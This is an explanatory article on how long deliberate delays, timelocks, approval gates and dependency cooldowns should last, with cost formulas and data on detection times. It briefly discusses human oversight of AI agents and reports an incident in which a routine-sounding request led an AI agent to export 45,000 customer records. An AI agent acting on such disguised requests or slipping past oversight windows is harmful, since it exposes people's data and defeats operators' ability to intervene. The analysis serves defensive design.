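# Choosing how long a deliberate delay on automated actions should be

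## What a deliberate delay does and what its length trades off

A deliberate delay is a waiting period built into a system between when a person or program orders an action and when the action takes effect. During the wait, somebody can still stop the action or get out of its way. Mail programs hold an outgoing message for a few seconds in case the sender wants it back, and some shop safes stay shut for several minutes after a clerk enters the right code. Software companies, stock exchanges, competition authorities, legislatures and some people who run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) also impose waits. These range from a few seconds to a month or more. A wait that is too short is useless, and one that is too long does needless harm by holding up the action.

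### A worked case

Suppose a company runs a program that changes the settings of its payment system. Each change waits in a queue before it goes live. One change in 100 is wrong, and a wrong change that goes live costs the company $1,000,000, which it can't recover. Staff review the queue and take six hours on average to notice a wrong change, which they then cancel. Every hour a change waits costs $100, mostly because the other 99 changes are fine and the company wants them.

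The delay length, T, is the time between when the program queues the change and when the change takes effect. The latency cost, c, is the harm done by each further unit of waiting, including the harm of holding back correct actions; here it is $100 an hour. Detection time, D, runs from the start of the problem until someone or something notices it, and reaction time, R, runs from then until the problem stops. In this company, R is the time it takes to press a cancel button, which is short enough to ignore for now.

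With no delay at all, each change carries an expected loss of $10,000 (one per cent of a million). To work out what a delay saves, one needs to know what share of errors staff notice within T hours, and an average of six hours doesn't settle that. The simplest assumption is that an error nobody has noticed yet is always equally likely to come to light in the next moment, however long it has been sitting there. The share caught is then F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/6), and the numbers come out like this:

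| Delay length | Wrong changes caught | Expected loss per change from those missed | Cost of waiting per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $10,000 | $0 |
| 1 hour | 15% | $8,465 | $100 |
| 6 hours | 63% | $3,679 | $600 |
| 12 hours | 86% | $1,353 | $1,200 |
| 24 hours | 98% | $183 | $2,400 |
| 48 hours | 99.97% | $3 | $4,800 |

A longer delay always catches more errors and always costs more. The first six hours of waiting cost $600 and remove about $6,300 of expected loss, while the second day costs $2,400 and removes only about $180. The combined cost of waiting and expected loss is lowest at just under 17 hours. A delay equal to the average detection time still misses more than a third of the errors.

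The table depends heavily on that assumption about detection. If staff instead notice half of all errors almost at once, because those errors are glaring, and the other half after about twelve hours, the average is still six hours. But a delay of a few minutes then lets staff catch half of the errors, and an eleven-hour delay lets them catch no more.

The example also takes for granted that staff can see an error while the change is still in the queue. For a payment with an extra zero that is reasonable. A setting that crashes a server only under heavy load looks perfectly innocent until it goes live, and for errors like that the wait catches nothing, however long it is. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, raise a version of this worry about pausing AI agents that write software: a developer who steps in too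 early may not yet have enough information to judge the decision, and one who steps in too late finds that other work already rests on it. (Theirs is a research proposal built on a review of 20 sources about slow software development, so it is an argument about timing and not a measurement of it.)

Latency cost varies a lot too. Hyperlane is software that connects blockchains. Its *Govern with timelocks* recommends a timelock, which is code that refuses to carry out an approved change until a set time has passed, especially for decisions that are important but rarely urgent. These decisions have a low c. A repair to a security hole that thieves are already using has a high c, so a company that gives both kinds of change the same delay has almost certainly chosen the wrong delay for one of them.

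### When a mistake can be undone

The delay in the example is worthwhile mainly because the million dollars can't be recovered. If staff could spend $5,000 to reverse a wrong change after it went live, the expected loss would be $50 per change, which is what half an hour of waiting costs. The company would do better to drop the delay and fix mistakes afterwards.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost nearly as much as the harm itself. The definition includes cost because almost anything can be repaired for enough money. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify the actions of AI agents along these lines. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be exactly reversed, because the agent can delete it. Booking a ticket can't be exactly reversed, but the agent can cancel it for a fee. They call an action irreversible when no remedy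 exists or the remedy is prohibitively expensive, such as a settled financial transaction or the deletion of data that nobody had backed up.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Because of the last condition, a mistake that is easy to undo at noon can be hard to undo by evening, and information that has reached an outsider can't be taken back. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file recovered the original exactly but erased the edits somebody else had made since.

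Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can call through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol, and put 115 of them, about a fifth, in the least reversible of five classes. Their work is a draft, done with help from an AI system. Sufi later re-rated 148 of the tools, also with AI suggestions. His ratings matched the originals for 75 tools, and he rated 67 as harder to undo. A fifth may well be too low, though a co-author's review isn't much of an independent check. In any case, most calls need no delay, so the length of a delay matters only for a minority of them.

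### Approvals, rate limits and slow machinery

People often use "delay" loosely for several other safeguards, including approval requirements. GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the manual for a service on which programmers store and release code, describes both. A team can set a deliberate delay with a "wait timer" of one minute to 43,200 minutes (30 days), after which the release proceeds by itself. The team can also set an approval requirement by naming up to six "required reviewers", and the release then waits until one of them approves it.

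A wait timer and an approval requirement differ in their expiry default, meaning what happens if nobody responds before the time is up. The action goes ahead under a wait timer but not under an approval requirement. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a job that nobody approves within 30 days fails automatically. Microsoft's *ManualValidation@1* describes a step that pauses a software release for a human check, with a setting that determines whether the step will "reject" or "resume" when the time runs out. The default is "reject", but the example on the same page uses "resume" with a limit of one day. A team that copies the example gets a one-day delay with an email notification, though it may well believe it has an approval step.

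If an action is rejected by default when the delay expires, a short delay doesn't reduce safety, but the work may have to be queued again. If the action goes ahead by default, the only protection is the time people have to stop it. In the worked case, a 24-hour delay over a weekend when nobody reads the queue costs $2,400 per change without preventing any harm.

Approval is the common choice for AI agents taking risky steps, but every request takes somebody's attention. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system of that name in which agents work alongside a person. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the person's approval, scrolling a page never does, and for a click on a button a second AI model decides whether to ask. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack and found that their approval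 rule would have stopped to ask 1,904 times, or on more than a fifth of all the agents' calls. Nobody had to answer those prompts, so the replay can't show whether people would have read them or just clicked yes. A delay requires no answer on the 99 correct changes, but somebody or something has to be watching.

Microsoft's *How to handle rate limiting* describes a rate limit as a cap on the number of requests that a service accepts in a given period. The cap doesn't delay the requests it allows, so if the company allowed ten changes a day and the wrong one was among them, it would go live at once. The cap does stop wrong changes from piling up before somebody notices the first. It therefore protects well against a program that sends a million spam messages but poorly against a single ruinous payment.

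An ordinary processing lag happens because the machinery is slow, as when a bank transfer waits for the overnight batch. A lag can protect people by accident if somebody happens to look and can cancel the action. In that case, an engineer who speeds up the machinery removes a safeguard that nobody had written down. Something like this seems to be happening in programming. Most of the literature that Reichel and colleagues reviewed assumes that developers write the code themselves, so they can think about whether a feature is a good idea while they type. An AI agent writes the code quickly, but the thinking takes as long as before. A team that wants the old thinking time back now has to add it deliberately.

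### What the wait is for

So far, the wait has been only a way to let a monitor catch an error. Its length then depends on how the monitoring works, not on the size of the error. If a script checks the queue every five minutes, the wait needs to be a little over five minutes. If a person reads the queue at nine each working morning, the wait needs to be about a day, except that a change queued at ten on a Friday has to wait 71 hours, until Monday's check.

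Noticing a mistake during the delay helps only if operators can still cancel the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "interruptibility" among its principles, meaning that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

A delay can also give people affected by a change time to leave. OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used open-source code for smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that often hold other people's money), gives two reasons for its timelock. The timelock warns a project's own team of each privileged action, so that the team can react if someone has hijacked an administrator's account. It also lets members leave if they dislike a change that management has approved. This second reason applies even if nobody has made an error and nobody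 can cancel the change. However, ordinary users must hear about the change and have time to act on it, and they are much slower than a monitoring team. The stated standard for Espresso Systems' *SafeExitTimelock*, a variant of the same code, is that the delay be long enough for users to leave.

If the company in the worked case wanted to protect a customer who checks her account every Sunday, it would need a delay of at least a week. At $100 an hour, a week's delay would cost $16,800 per change, more than the $10,000 that errors would cost with no delay. Catching errors could not justify the wait by itself, so the company would have to think the customer's freedom to leave was worth the money.

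A third use is to let the person who gave the order reconsider. Nobody has to detect anything, because the person already has all the facts and needs time to calm down or think again. Someone who tells a program in annoyance to delete a shared project may need until the next morning, while someone who has just typed the wrong address into an email needs ten seconds. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) treats rules about the timing of laws partly as a remedy for bad deliberation in legislatures. With AI agents, people often reconsider because they watch the work. Zhai and colleagues point out that the longer a task runs, the more likely the user is to see intermediate results and realise that she left out a constraint. The program itself gains nothing from the pause, because the same check on the same data will give the same answer an hour later.

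Finally, a delay can keep an attacker exposed for longer. The security writer Winn Schwartau gives the example of a smash-and-grab at a jeweller's. The alarm goes off in about a second, and the robbers plan to leave within two minutes because they assume the police need that long to arrive. A window that holds for five minutes ruins that plan. Five minutes is enough here because an alarm detects the attack and the robber has to stand in the street while the time passes. It would be far too short for the staff in the worked case, who need hours to notice anything. The robber can undermine the delay by cutting the alarm wire first. Exposure also helps only if the attacker has to be there. A thief who queues a withdrawal with a stolen password can wait out a two-day delay at home, so that delay helps only if the owner notices.

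Real delays tend to do several of these jobs at once. Morpho, a blockchain lending service, has a timelock on its vaults that gives appointed guardians time to intervene and depositors time to withdraw. Its length has to suit the slower group, and it delays every change, including urgent ones. In August 2021 a researcher found a flaw in OpenZeppelin's timelock that could let an attacker cut the delay to zero. The team of one exposed project needed to shut the attacker out at once, but its own timelock would have delayed the fix, so the team used the flaw to skip the wait.

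## The delay must outlast detection and reaction

A useful delay has to satisfy P > D + R, a formula Schwartau put forward in the late 1990s. P is protection time, or how long a barrier holds before the harm happens. D and R are detection time and reaction time, as in the worked case.

For a bank vault, P is the time a torch takes to burn through the wall, which engineers can work out from the torch's temperature. The vault is good enough if the police arrive sooner than that. In the smash-and-grab at the jeweller's, one hammer blow gets the robbers inside, so P is zero and they have all of D + R, 121 seconds, in the shop. Schwartau calls this sum the exposure time, and the owner has to decide how much jewellery she can afford to lose in it.

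Schwartau sets P to zero for computer networks as well, because nobody knows how long a firewall will hold against a new attack. The operator of a deliberate delay, however, chooses how long it lasts, so P is known, provided nobody can skip the wait. If nothing else stands between a queued action and the harm, P equals the delay length T, and the formula becomes T > D + R.

This reasoning appeared earlier in physical security. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on protecting buildings, describes a race between intruder and guards that begins when a sensor goes off. Walls and locks are meant to slow the intruder from then until the guards arrive. A barrier therefore doesn't help if the intruder gets through it before the alarm sounds. For example, a fence that takes ten minutes to cut gives the guards no extra time if the only sensor is on the inner door. The same mistake is easy to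 make with a queue. If reviewers get an email one hour before a change goes live and don't otherwise look at the queue, a 24-hour delay protects no better than a one-hour delay.

### Reaction time follows the calendar

Reaction can take much longer than detection. In Schwartau's network example, an excellent detector spots an attack in ten seconds. The alert then takes two minutes to reach somebody, that person takes five minutes to get to a place where she can act, and the repair takes two more. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, so an instant detector would save only ten seconds. Schwartau admits that the five-minute figure is generous to his audiences, and he puts the alerting step as high as 64 hours in some cases, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

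*When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes the hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome in February 2014. The co-pilot told ground control that he had hijacked the plane, which made detection easy. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the Air Force didn't operate before eight on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends. Its reaction time at that hour was therefore at least about two hours, and on a Saturday morning it would have been about 50 hours.

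A company can work out what its own office hours do to a delay. Suppose a reviewer works from nine to five, Monday to Friday. She spots every wrong change at once if she is at her desk, and otherwise as soon as she comes in. The program queues changes at all hours. The share of wrong changes that she stops then depends on the delay as follows:

| Delay length | Wrong changes stopped |
|---|---|
| A few minutes | 24% |
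| 8 hours | 48% |
| 16 hours | 71% |
| 24 hours | 76% |
| 48 hours | 90% |
| Just over 64 hours | 100% |

A one-day delay lets through almost a quarter of the wrong changes, all of them queued between Friday evening and Sunday morning. If someone glanced at the queue at noon on Saturday and Sunday, the delay needed for full coverage would fall from 64 hours to 24. Those two checks would probably be much less of a burden than making every change wait another 40 hours.

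These percentages apply to accidents, which happen at random times. An attacker who knows the office hours will queue his change just after five on Friday. The 48-hour delay that stops 90% of accidents won't stop him, because it ends on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

### How long problems go unnoticed

The reviewer in that example never misses an error, but real monitors do. Detection time also varies between errors, so a delay can rarely exceed every possible D + R. The practical question is what share of errors have a D + R shorter than T.

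Farhang and Grossklags studied detection times using a public database of 5,856 disclosed data breaches. Of these, 1,795 involved malicious software or hacking, but only 150 had an exact time of discovery. Detection took about 198 days on average for those 150, ranging from 10 hours to six years. Defenders found about 23% within 20 days, 33% within 60 days and 72% within 198 days.

Under the simple assumption behind the worked case, an average of 198 days would mean that defenders found only 10% of breaches within 20 days and 63% within 198. The real breaches look more like a mixture of some that defenders find fairly quickly and others that go undetected for years and raise the average. The six-year case alone accounts for about two weeks of the 198 days, and Farhang and Grossklags suspect its date is wrong.

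The data are thin and nearly a decade old, and they exclude undiscovered breaches. But they suggest that a delay is the wrong tool for ordinary break-ins. To outlast detection in even half of these cases, a delay would have to run for more than two months. Only five entries gave an exact time for the theft of data, ranging from two days to two months. Four of the five also gave a definite discovery time, and in all four the theft came first.

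Newer figures don't look better for defenders. IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches, as summarised in Heffner's *patch fast let it bake*, put the time to resolve a breach through a supplier at 267 days, longer than for any other route. Resolving a breach includes reaction, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 198 days. Intruders can get in very quickly, since automated build systems pull in malicious software releases within minutes of publication, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. No company would accept a delay of 267 days on its own updates. A much shorter delay can still work if somebody other than the victim detects the attack, which is how the best-measured deliberate delay works.

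### Waiting before installing new software

Most programs are built largely from packages, which are code that other people wrote and published on a public registry. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version of a popular package on npm, the largest JavaScript registry, and update bots will then offer it to thousands of projects. In September 2025 an attacker did this to chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The registry removed the bad versions after roughly two hours.

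A "cooldown" is a setting that makes a tool ignore any release younger than a set age. The user only has to wait until other people have found the malicious version and the registry has deleted it, so D + R is the time that the version stays online.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 documented attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone stole a maintainer's credentials. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, at most 2.5 days. He also reviewed every npm malware advisory (a public warning about a malicious package) from April 2023 to September 2026 and measured how soon a warning appeared for 4,229 malicious versions.

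| Length of wait | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 | Share of 4,229 malicious versions with a public warning by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

A seven-day wait demonstrably keeps out every release but one, whose removal time is unknown. The others were all gone after 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have done as well as a seven-day wait on this sample. Only 17 of the removal times are exact and 20 are upper limits, so some releases may have disappeared sooner. The 41 releases came from only 12 attacks, so they aren't independent tests. A one-day wait would have completely stopped 10 of the attacks, and a seven-day wait 11.

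These are also well-documented attacks, mostly on packages that many people watch. The wider count is less reassuring. Three quarters of the malicious versions had a warning within a day, but fewer than a third of the rest got one in the next six days. The chance that somebody notices in the next moment, given that nobody has yet (the hazard rate), drops sharply after the first day. A malicious release that goes unnoticed for a day is probably harder to spot, or in a package that few people look at. Warnings often come after the registry has removed a release, so the table understates how fast the danger passes, though it's unclear by how much.

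A single campaign can also shift the whole distribution of warning times. Of the 4,229 versions, 507 belonged to packages that had earlier releases with a verified record of how the maintainers published them. Only 48% of those 507 had a warning within a week, and two campaigns supplied about 70% of them. Setting a delay from last year's average therefore assumes that the next attack will resemble last year's.

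Santos-Grueiro mainly studied a different defence. The package manager pnpm, which downloads packages for developers, can refuse a release whose publishing record is weaker than an earlier version's. This rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, while a one-day wait kept out 36. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 1.6% of popular packages, mostly because of a single legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. But it flagged all five releases that a one-day wait let through, so the two defences complement each other.

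### Three days or eight

GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before it proposes a new version. GitHub based the length on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. In several of them, the registry removed the malicious versions within hours. GitHub says that three days is longer than most of these attacks last, that it doesn't hold updates back longer than necessary, and that other tools already used the same delay.

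The choice of three days may partly come from npm's rule on withdrawing releases. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a cooldown to Renovate, a rival bot that added such a setting in 2019. The setting was meant to protect projects from withdrawn releases, not malware. The npm registry lets publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break a project that had already adopted it. A three-day wait covers that period exactly.

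Tassio (2026), a researcher at the University of Kansas, combined the detection history in GitHub's advisory database with npm download counts and concluded that an eight-day delay brings significant security benefits with little or no harm to developers. This differs from GitHub's recommendation of three days mostly because the two count different attacks. GitHub looked at famous incidents, which end quickly. The advisory database also includes attacks on obscure packages, which take longer to detect, and the share of attacks detected is still rising after a week. Three days looks sufficient for a project that uses only very popular packages, and the case for eight gets stronger as the packages get more obscure.

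Delays in other tools vary widely. Nesbitt lists two hours for extensions to the code editor VS Code, 48 hours on a community server for the Ruby language, and a fixed 21 days for automatic upgrades from the security company Snyk. He favours a seven-day baseline and cites an analysis by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Datadog Security Labs thinks even a one-day delay would have stopped the spread of the malicious versions of axios, a widely used package that an attacker took over in March 2026.

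Tanaka and colleagues studied the delays that projects choose for themselves. Among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, they found 1,462 that actively used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, before the three-day default, 135 of them (about 9%) switched on a cooldown. General delays were seven days in 64% of cases and ranged from 2 to 42 days. Six later changes raised the delay from three or four days to seven, and none lowered it.

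Few of these projects seem to have worked out how long their cooldown should be. In 43 of the 135 cases, the project added the cooldown because a checking program had flagged its settings. Tanaka and colleagues name zizmor as an example, and according to Nesbitt, by default it flags any cooldown shorter than seven days. That default probably explains a good part of the 64%. Tanaka and colleagues say their data don't show that seven days, or three, is the best length. They counted settings, not infections, so they also can't show whether the projects that waited suffered fewer attacks.

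Two projects with the same delay setting may not get the same protection. By default, pnpm 11 waits one day before installing a new release, but it installs a younger one if no matching release is old enough. If the user sets the wait explicitly, recent versions of pnpm do not install a younger release. Protection also depends on when the wait starts. For one type of component, Dependabot counts from the date the author wrote the code rather than the release date, so a version written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait immediately.

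### If everyone waits, who notices?

The data on malicious releases come from a period in which most projects installed new versions immediately. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that cooldowns only work because other people don't use them. Those people install the bad version, get hacked and raise the alarm, which benefits the ones who waited. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, accepts the claim that cooldowns are easy, but not that they are free or very effective.

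The objection is serious because D isn't a fixed property of an attack. If victims did all the detecting and everyone waited seven days, the first infections would happen on day seven, detection would follow a few hours later, and the wait would protect nobody. The 3.1-hour median would then be useless as a guide, because it depends on some people installing early.

Much of the detection would continue even if everyone waited, because automated scanners and security researchers examine new releases whether or not anyone has installed them, and maintainers may notice a release that they didn't make. Paterson himself thinks that the scanners are getting very good and that giving them more time would be an easy gain. The protection lost through universal waiting depends on how many malicious releases came to light only because they had harmed someone. The loss would be small if scanners found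 most of them and large if victims did. Santos-Grueiro's figures don't show which is the case, because they give only the time at which each release disappeared.

It will be a long time before everyone waits. Paterson points out that a single install command typed outside the project's settings skips the cooldown, which he counts as a weakness. The same gap means that some people will keep installing releases early for some time, though relying on them is an unattractive basis for a security policy.

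His alternative is to move the delay to the registry, in what he calls an upload queue. The registry would show a new release to scanners, volunteers and the package's own maintainers some days before making it public. In most of these attacks the whole release is unauthorised, so an email telling the maintainers that version 2.4.1 has entered the queue might be enough to expose it. Detection would then take only as long as the maintainers take to read their email, and it wouldn't depend on someone being hacked first.

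Paterson cites Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, as a precedent. A new Debian package waits two to ten days before it moves into the "testing" edition. This isn't an exact precedent for detecting problems without anyone running the package first because, as Nesbitt explains, the package first goes into an edition called "unstable", which people do run. Unlike developers who have never heard of cooldowns, these users have at least chosen to go first.

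A central queue delays everyone, including a company that urgently needs to fix a bug for a customer. Paterson would let such companies pay for a faster manual review, with the automated checks still running in full. This seems better than thousands of separate settings, but the registries would have to build and staff it, whereas a cooldown takes one line in a file.

### Waiting for a security fix

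Willison (2026) favours cooldowns but sees one real argument against them, which is that some updates fix security holes, and waiting gives attackers more time to use them. *YUL* (2026) notes that projects with update bots already run on old versions for a while, because a bot runs on a schedule and detects an outdated package only after a developer has uploaded the project. A cooldown adds days to that. The schedule can also lengthen the cooldown. If a bot checks once a week and finds a two-day-old release, a three-day rule makes it wait until the next check, when the release is nine days old.

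Tools usually exempt security fixes from the cooldown. Dependabot proposes these fixes immediately and switches off any cooldown in the package managers pnpm and Yarn that would block them. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown automatically if the version a project currently uses has a known security problem. Other tools instead let the user set the cooldown to zero for one command.

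An automatic exemption works only if someone has published a warning about the old version. If a maintainer fixes a vulnerability without announcing it, or releases the fix some days before the warning, the update waits like any other. Willison advises reading the release notes of one's dependencies and paying particular attention to advisories. That is sensible, but it requires the steady attention that people install update bots to avoid.

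Even so, delaying updates is a fairly good trade-off if those that fix a vulnerability under active attack are exempt, as they should be. Most updates are not urgent, so waiting a few days for them does little harm, and the first day alone keeps out most known attacks of this type. How much longer than a day to wait depends on whether catching a few more attacks justifies the harm of waiting, which the formula P > D + R doesn't take into account.

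### Problems that outlast the wait

A cooldown does little against a patient attacker. GitHub lists dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems as cases a cooldown won't reliably catch. Sabotage that visibly breaks programs may be a less clear example, since it should be discovered about as fast as a theft. In the XZ Utils attack, discovered in 2024, the attacker ran a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust before planting a backdoor. The release then looked like an ordinary update from a legitimate source. For a dormant backdoor, D in the formula can be months or years, and a delay long enough to outlast it would amount to never updating.

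An attacker can also adapt to the delay. If three days becomes standard, malicious code can stay inactive for the first four. Monitors that look for suspicious behaviour would detect none until the code had reached everyone who waited, and if the wait were lengthened to a week, attackers could keep the code inactive for longer. Staying inactive carries some risk for the attacker, though, because the release is public for the extra days. Scanners can analyse its code without running it, and a maintainer may notice a version that she never published.

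## Finding the length with the lowest expected cost

A company that knows its detection and reaction times still has to decide how many slow-to-surface errors are worth waiting for. To compare the extra errors caught with the extra cost of waiting, it can put both in money. If p is the share of changes that are wrong and L is the loss when a wrong change goes live, a delay of length T has an expected cost per change of

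C(T) = cT + pL(1 − F(T))

The term cT is the cost of waiting. The rest is the chance that a change is wrong, times the loss, times the share of errors that nobody notices in time. The payment company's costs in the table come from this formula, with a reaction time of zero.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose the delay already lasts T hours and the company considers adding one more. The extra hour costs c. It saves pL times the share of errors that staff would notice during that particular hour, which is the slope of F at T, written f(T). Lengthening the delay pays as long as the saving is larger than c, so the best length is where

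pL · f(T) = c

Calculus gives the same answer, since the derivative of C(T) is c − pL · f(T) and the derivative is zero at a minimum.

The condition can lead to the wrong delay when staff notice errors in waves. In the earlier variant of the example, they notice half of all errors almost at once and the other half after about twelve hours. After the first few minutes, another hour of delay catches nothing, so a company following the condition would stop there, at an expected cost of about $5,000 per change. A delay of just over twelve hours catches every error and costs $1,200. The company can avoid this mistake by calculating the total cost at zero and at every length that meets the condition, then choosing the length with the lowest cost.

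With a constant detection rate there is only one candidate. Let λ be the rate, which is one divided by the average detection time. Then F(T) = 1 − e^(−λT) and f(T) = λe^(−λT), and the condition becomes

λpL · e^(−λT) = c

Dividing by c and taking logarithms gives

T* = (1/λ) ln(λpL/c)

If λpL is no greater than c, even the first moment of waiting costs at least as much as it saves, so the best delay is zero.

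The formula comes from software testing. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit it to a 1980 paper by Okumoto and Goel on when to stop testing software and release it. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) restate the model in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*. Testing costs a fixed amount per unit of time, the testers find each fault at a constant rate, and a fault costs more to fix after release than before. In place of pL, the model uses the expected number of faults times that extra cost. The best testing time can also be zero, when testing is so expensive that the developer should release at once.

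### The payment system, solved

In the worked case, λ is 1/6 per hour, pL is $10,000 and c is $100 an hour.

1. λpL = $1,667 an hour, the rate at which the first moments of waiting save money.
2. λpL/c = 16.67, and its natural logarithm is 2.81.
3. T* = 6 × 2.81, or about 16.9 hours.
4. Waiting that long costs $1,690 and leaves $600 of expected loss, for a total of about $2,290.

The expected cost is $10,000 with no delay and about $4,800 with a 48-hour delay. The seventeenth hour of waiting costs $100 and prevents $107 of expected loss, while the eighteenth would prevent only $90, so the lowest-cost delay is about 17 hours. With that delay, about $600 of expected loss remains, which equals the cost of six hours of waiting (c/λ). A larger L would leave this amount unchanged, because the company would wait somewhat longer.

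The total expected cost is lowest at the length where one cost falls exactly as fast as the other rises, and the two costs are not necessarily equal there. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) incorrectly treats the two points as the same in general. The expected cost of installing a faulty security fix falls as other people try it, while the expected cost of a break-in rises, and the paper advises installing when the two are equal because that "minimizes the total risk of loss". For the payment company, the costs are equal at about 12.5 hours, where the total is roughly $2,500, or 9% above the minimum.

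### How exact the estimates need to be

A mistake of more than four hours adds only 9% because the cost curve is nearly flat around its lowest point.

| Delay length | Total expected cost per change | Above the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $4,279 | 87% |
| 12 hours | $2,553 | 12% |
| 16.9 hours | $2,288 | – |
| 20 hours | $2,357 | 3% |
| 24 hours | $2,583 | 13% |
| 30 hours | $3,067 | 34% |

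Any delay between about 12.5 and 23 hours costs less than 10% more than the best one. However, a delay that is too short costs more than one that is too long by the same amount. Twelve hours too short adds about $2,630 per change, while twelve hours too long adds about $680. A company that is unsure should therefore choose the longer delay, at least when all the lengths it is considering are well above zero.

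Rough inputs are good enough for the same reason. A company that guesses waiting costs $100 an hour and chooses a 16.9-hour delay pays 6 or 7% more than necessary if the true figure is $50 or $200. Errors in detection time matter more. The same delay costs 11% more than the best length if detection takes staff twelve hours on average, and 28% more if it takes three.

Cost also changes little near its minimum in real data. Nagaraju and Fiondella used a published record of 397 faults that testers found in one program. They assumed that fixing a fault costs $100 before release and $15,000 after, and that each unit of testing time costs $20. With hindsight, the cheapest time to release was after 79,397 units of testing. The formula, fitted to the whole record, gave 60,069 units, about a quarter earlier, and releasing then would have cost only 4% more.

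A manager doesn't have the whole record, though. When Nagaraju and Fiondella refitted the formula every 500 units, using only the faults found so far, it first indicated release at 30,500 units. Releasing then would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best time, while waiting until 51,000 units would have cut the excess to 0.3%. They suggest releasing only after many refits in a row have indicated it. This is one data set with invented prices, but the early error was toward releasing too soon, which is the more expensive direction.

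Health officials face the same trade-off when they decide how long to monitor people who may carry a disease. Haas (2014), in *On the Quarantine Period for Ebola Virus*, found no systematic discussion of why the quarantine was 21 days, and estimated that 0.2 to 12% of infected people might fall ill after it ended. Reich, Lessler and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the Risk and Cost of Active Monitoring for Infectious Diseases*, compared the costs for New York City, where monitoring one person cost $10 to $20 a day and a missed case could cost millions. The lowest-cost period was 21 days, the usual figure, for people at low risk and 31 days for people at higher risk. Raising the top daily cost from $20 to $40 shortened each period by only two or three days.

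They also found that the spread of incubation times matters as much as the typical time. The median incubation time is 12.2 days for smallpox and 8.9 days for Ebola, but 95% of smallpox cases show symptoms within 15.8 days, compared with 20.3 days for Ebola.

### The minimum useful delay

So far a noticed error stops at once. Suppose instead that the staff need a fixed time R to stop a change after noticing that it is wrong, perhaps because only one manager can cancel it. They then have to notice the error at least R hours before the delay ends. The cost is

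C(T) = cT + pL when T is R or less

C(T) = cT + pL(1 − F(T − R)) when T is longer than R

A delay shorter than R catches nothing, and each hour of it adds $100. If R is three hours, a two-hour delay costs $10,200 per change, which is worse than no delay. The best length is R plus 16.9 hours, the best length when R is zero. That makes 19.9 hours, at a cost of about $2,590 per change. If R is 24 hours, the delay has to reach almost 26 hours to break even with no delay, and the best length is about 41 hours.

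The company therefore has to choose between no delay and one comfortably longer than R. It can't find the best length by starting with a short delay and lengthening it while the results improve, because the results get worse before they get better. A team that tries one hour, sees no fewer incidents and concludes that delays don't work may have tried a delay shorter than R. Once R exceeds about 77 hours, the company should use no delay, because even the best nonzero delay costs more than the errors do.

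*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects incidents in which an AI agent worked through a series of steps, so somebody could in principle have stepped in, but the window closed before anyone could use it. In one, a request worded like routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. Nobody had to approve the export, and the firm logged it only after the data had left. A delay would have helped only if it had been longer than R and the log entry, or some other alert, had come at its start.

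### Errors nobody notices, and deadlines

Let u be the share of errors that never come to light in the queue, like the setting that fails only under heavy load. The curve F(T) then levels off at 1 − u, and the best delay becomes

T* = (1/λ) ln(λ(1 − u)pL/c)

If staff can't notice 30% of the errors (u = 30%), the company's best delay falls from 16.9 to 14.7 hours, while its total cost rises from $2,290 to about $5,070, because no delay can prevent $3,000 of the expected loss. A company with more hidden errors should therefore use a shorter delay. If staff could notice fewer than 6% of the errors, the best delay would be zero. The money would be much better spent on improving tests.

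The cost of waiting may also jump at a deadline. Suppose a change must go live within four hours to catch a payroll run, and missing the run adds a fixed penalty. The choice is then between releasing the change just before the deadline, at an expected cost of about $5,530, and waiting the full 16.9 hours, at $2,290 plus the penalty. The company should meet the deadline only if the penalty is more than about $3,250. If the deadline were fifteen hours away, meeting it would cost only about $30 more than waiting the ideal length, so almost any penalty would justify it. Nagaraju and Fiondella mention a 1983 paper by Koch and Kubat that added a penalty for late release to the testing model.

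### The ten-minute wait at Microsoft

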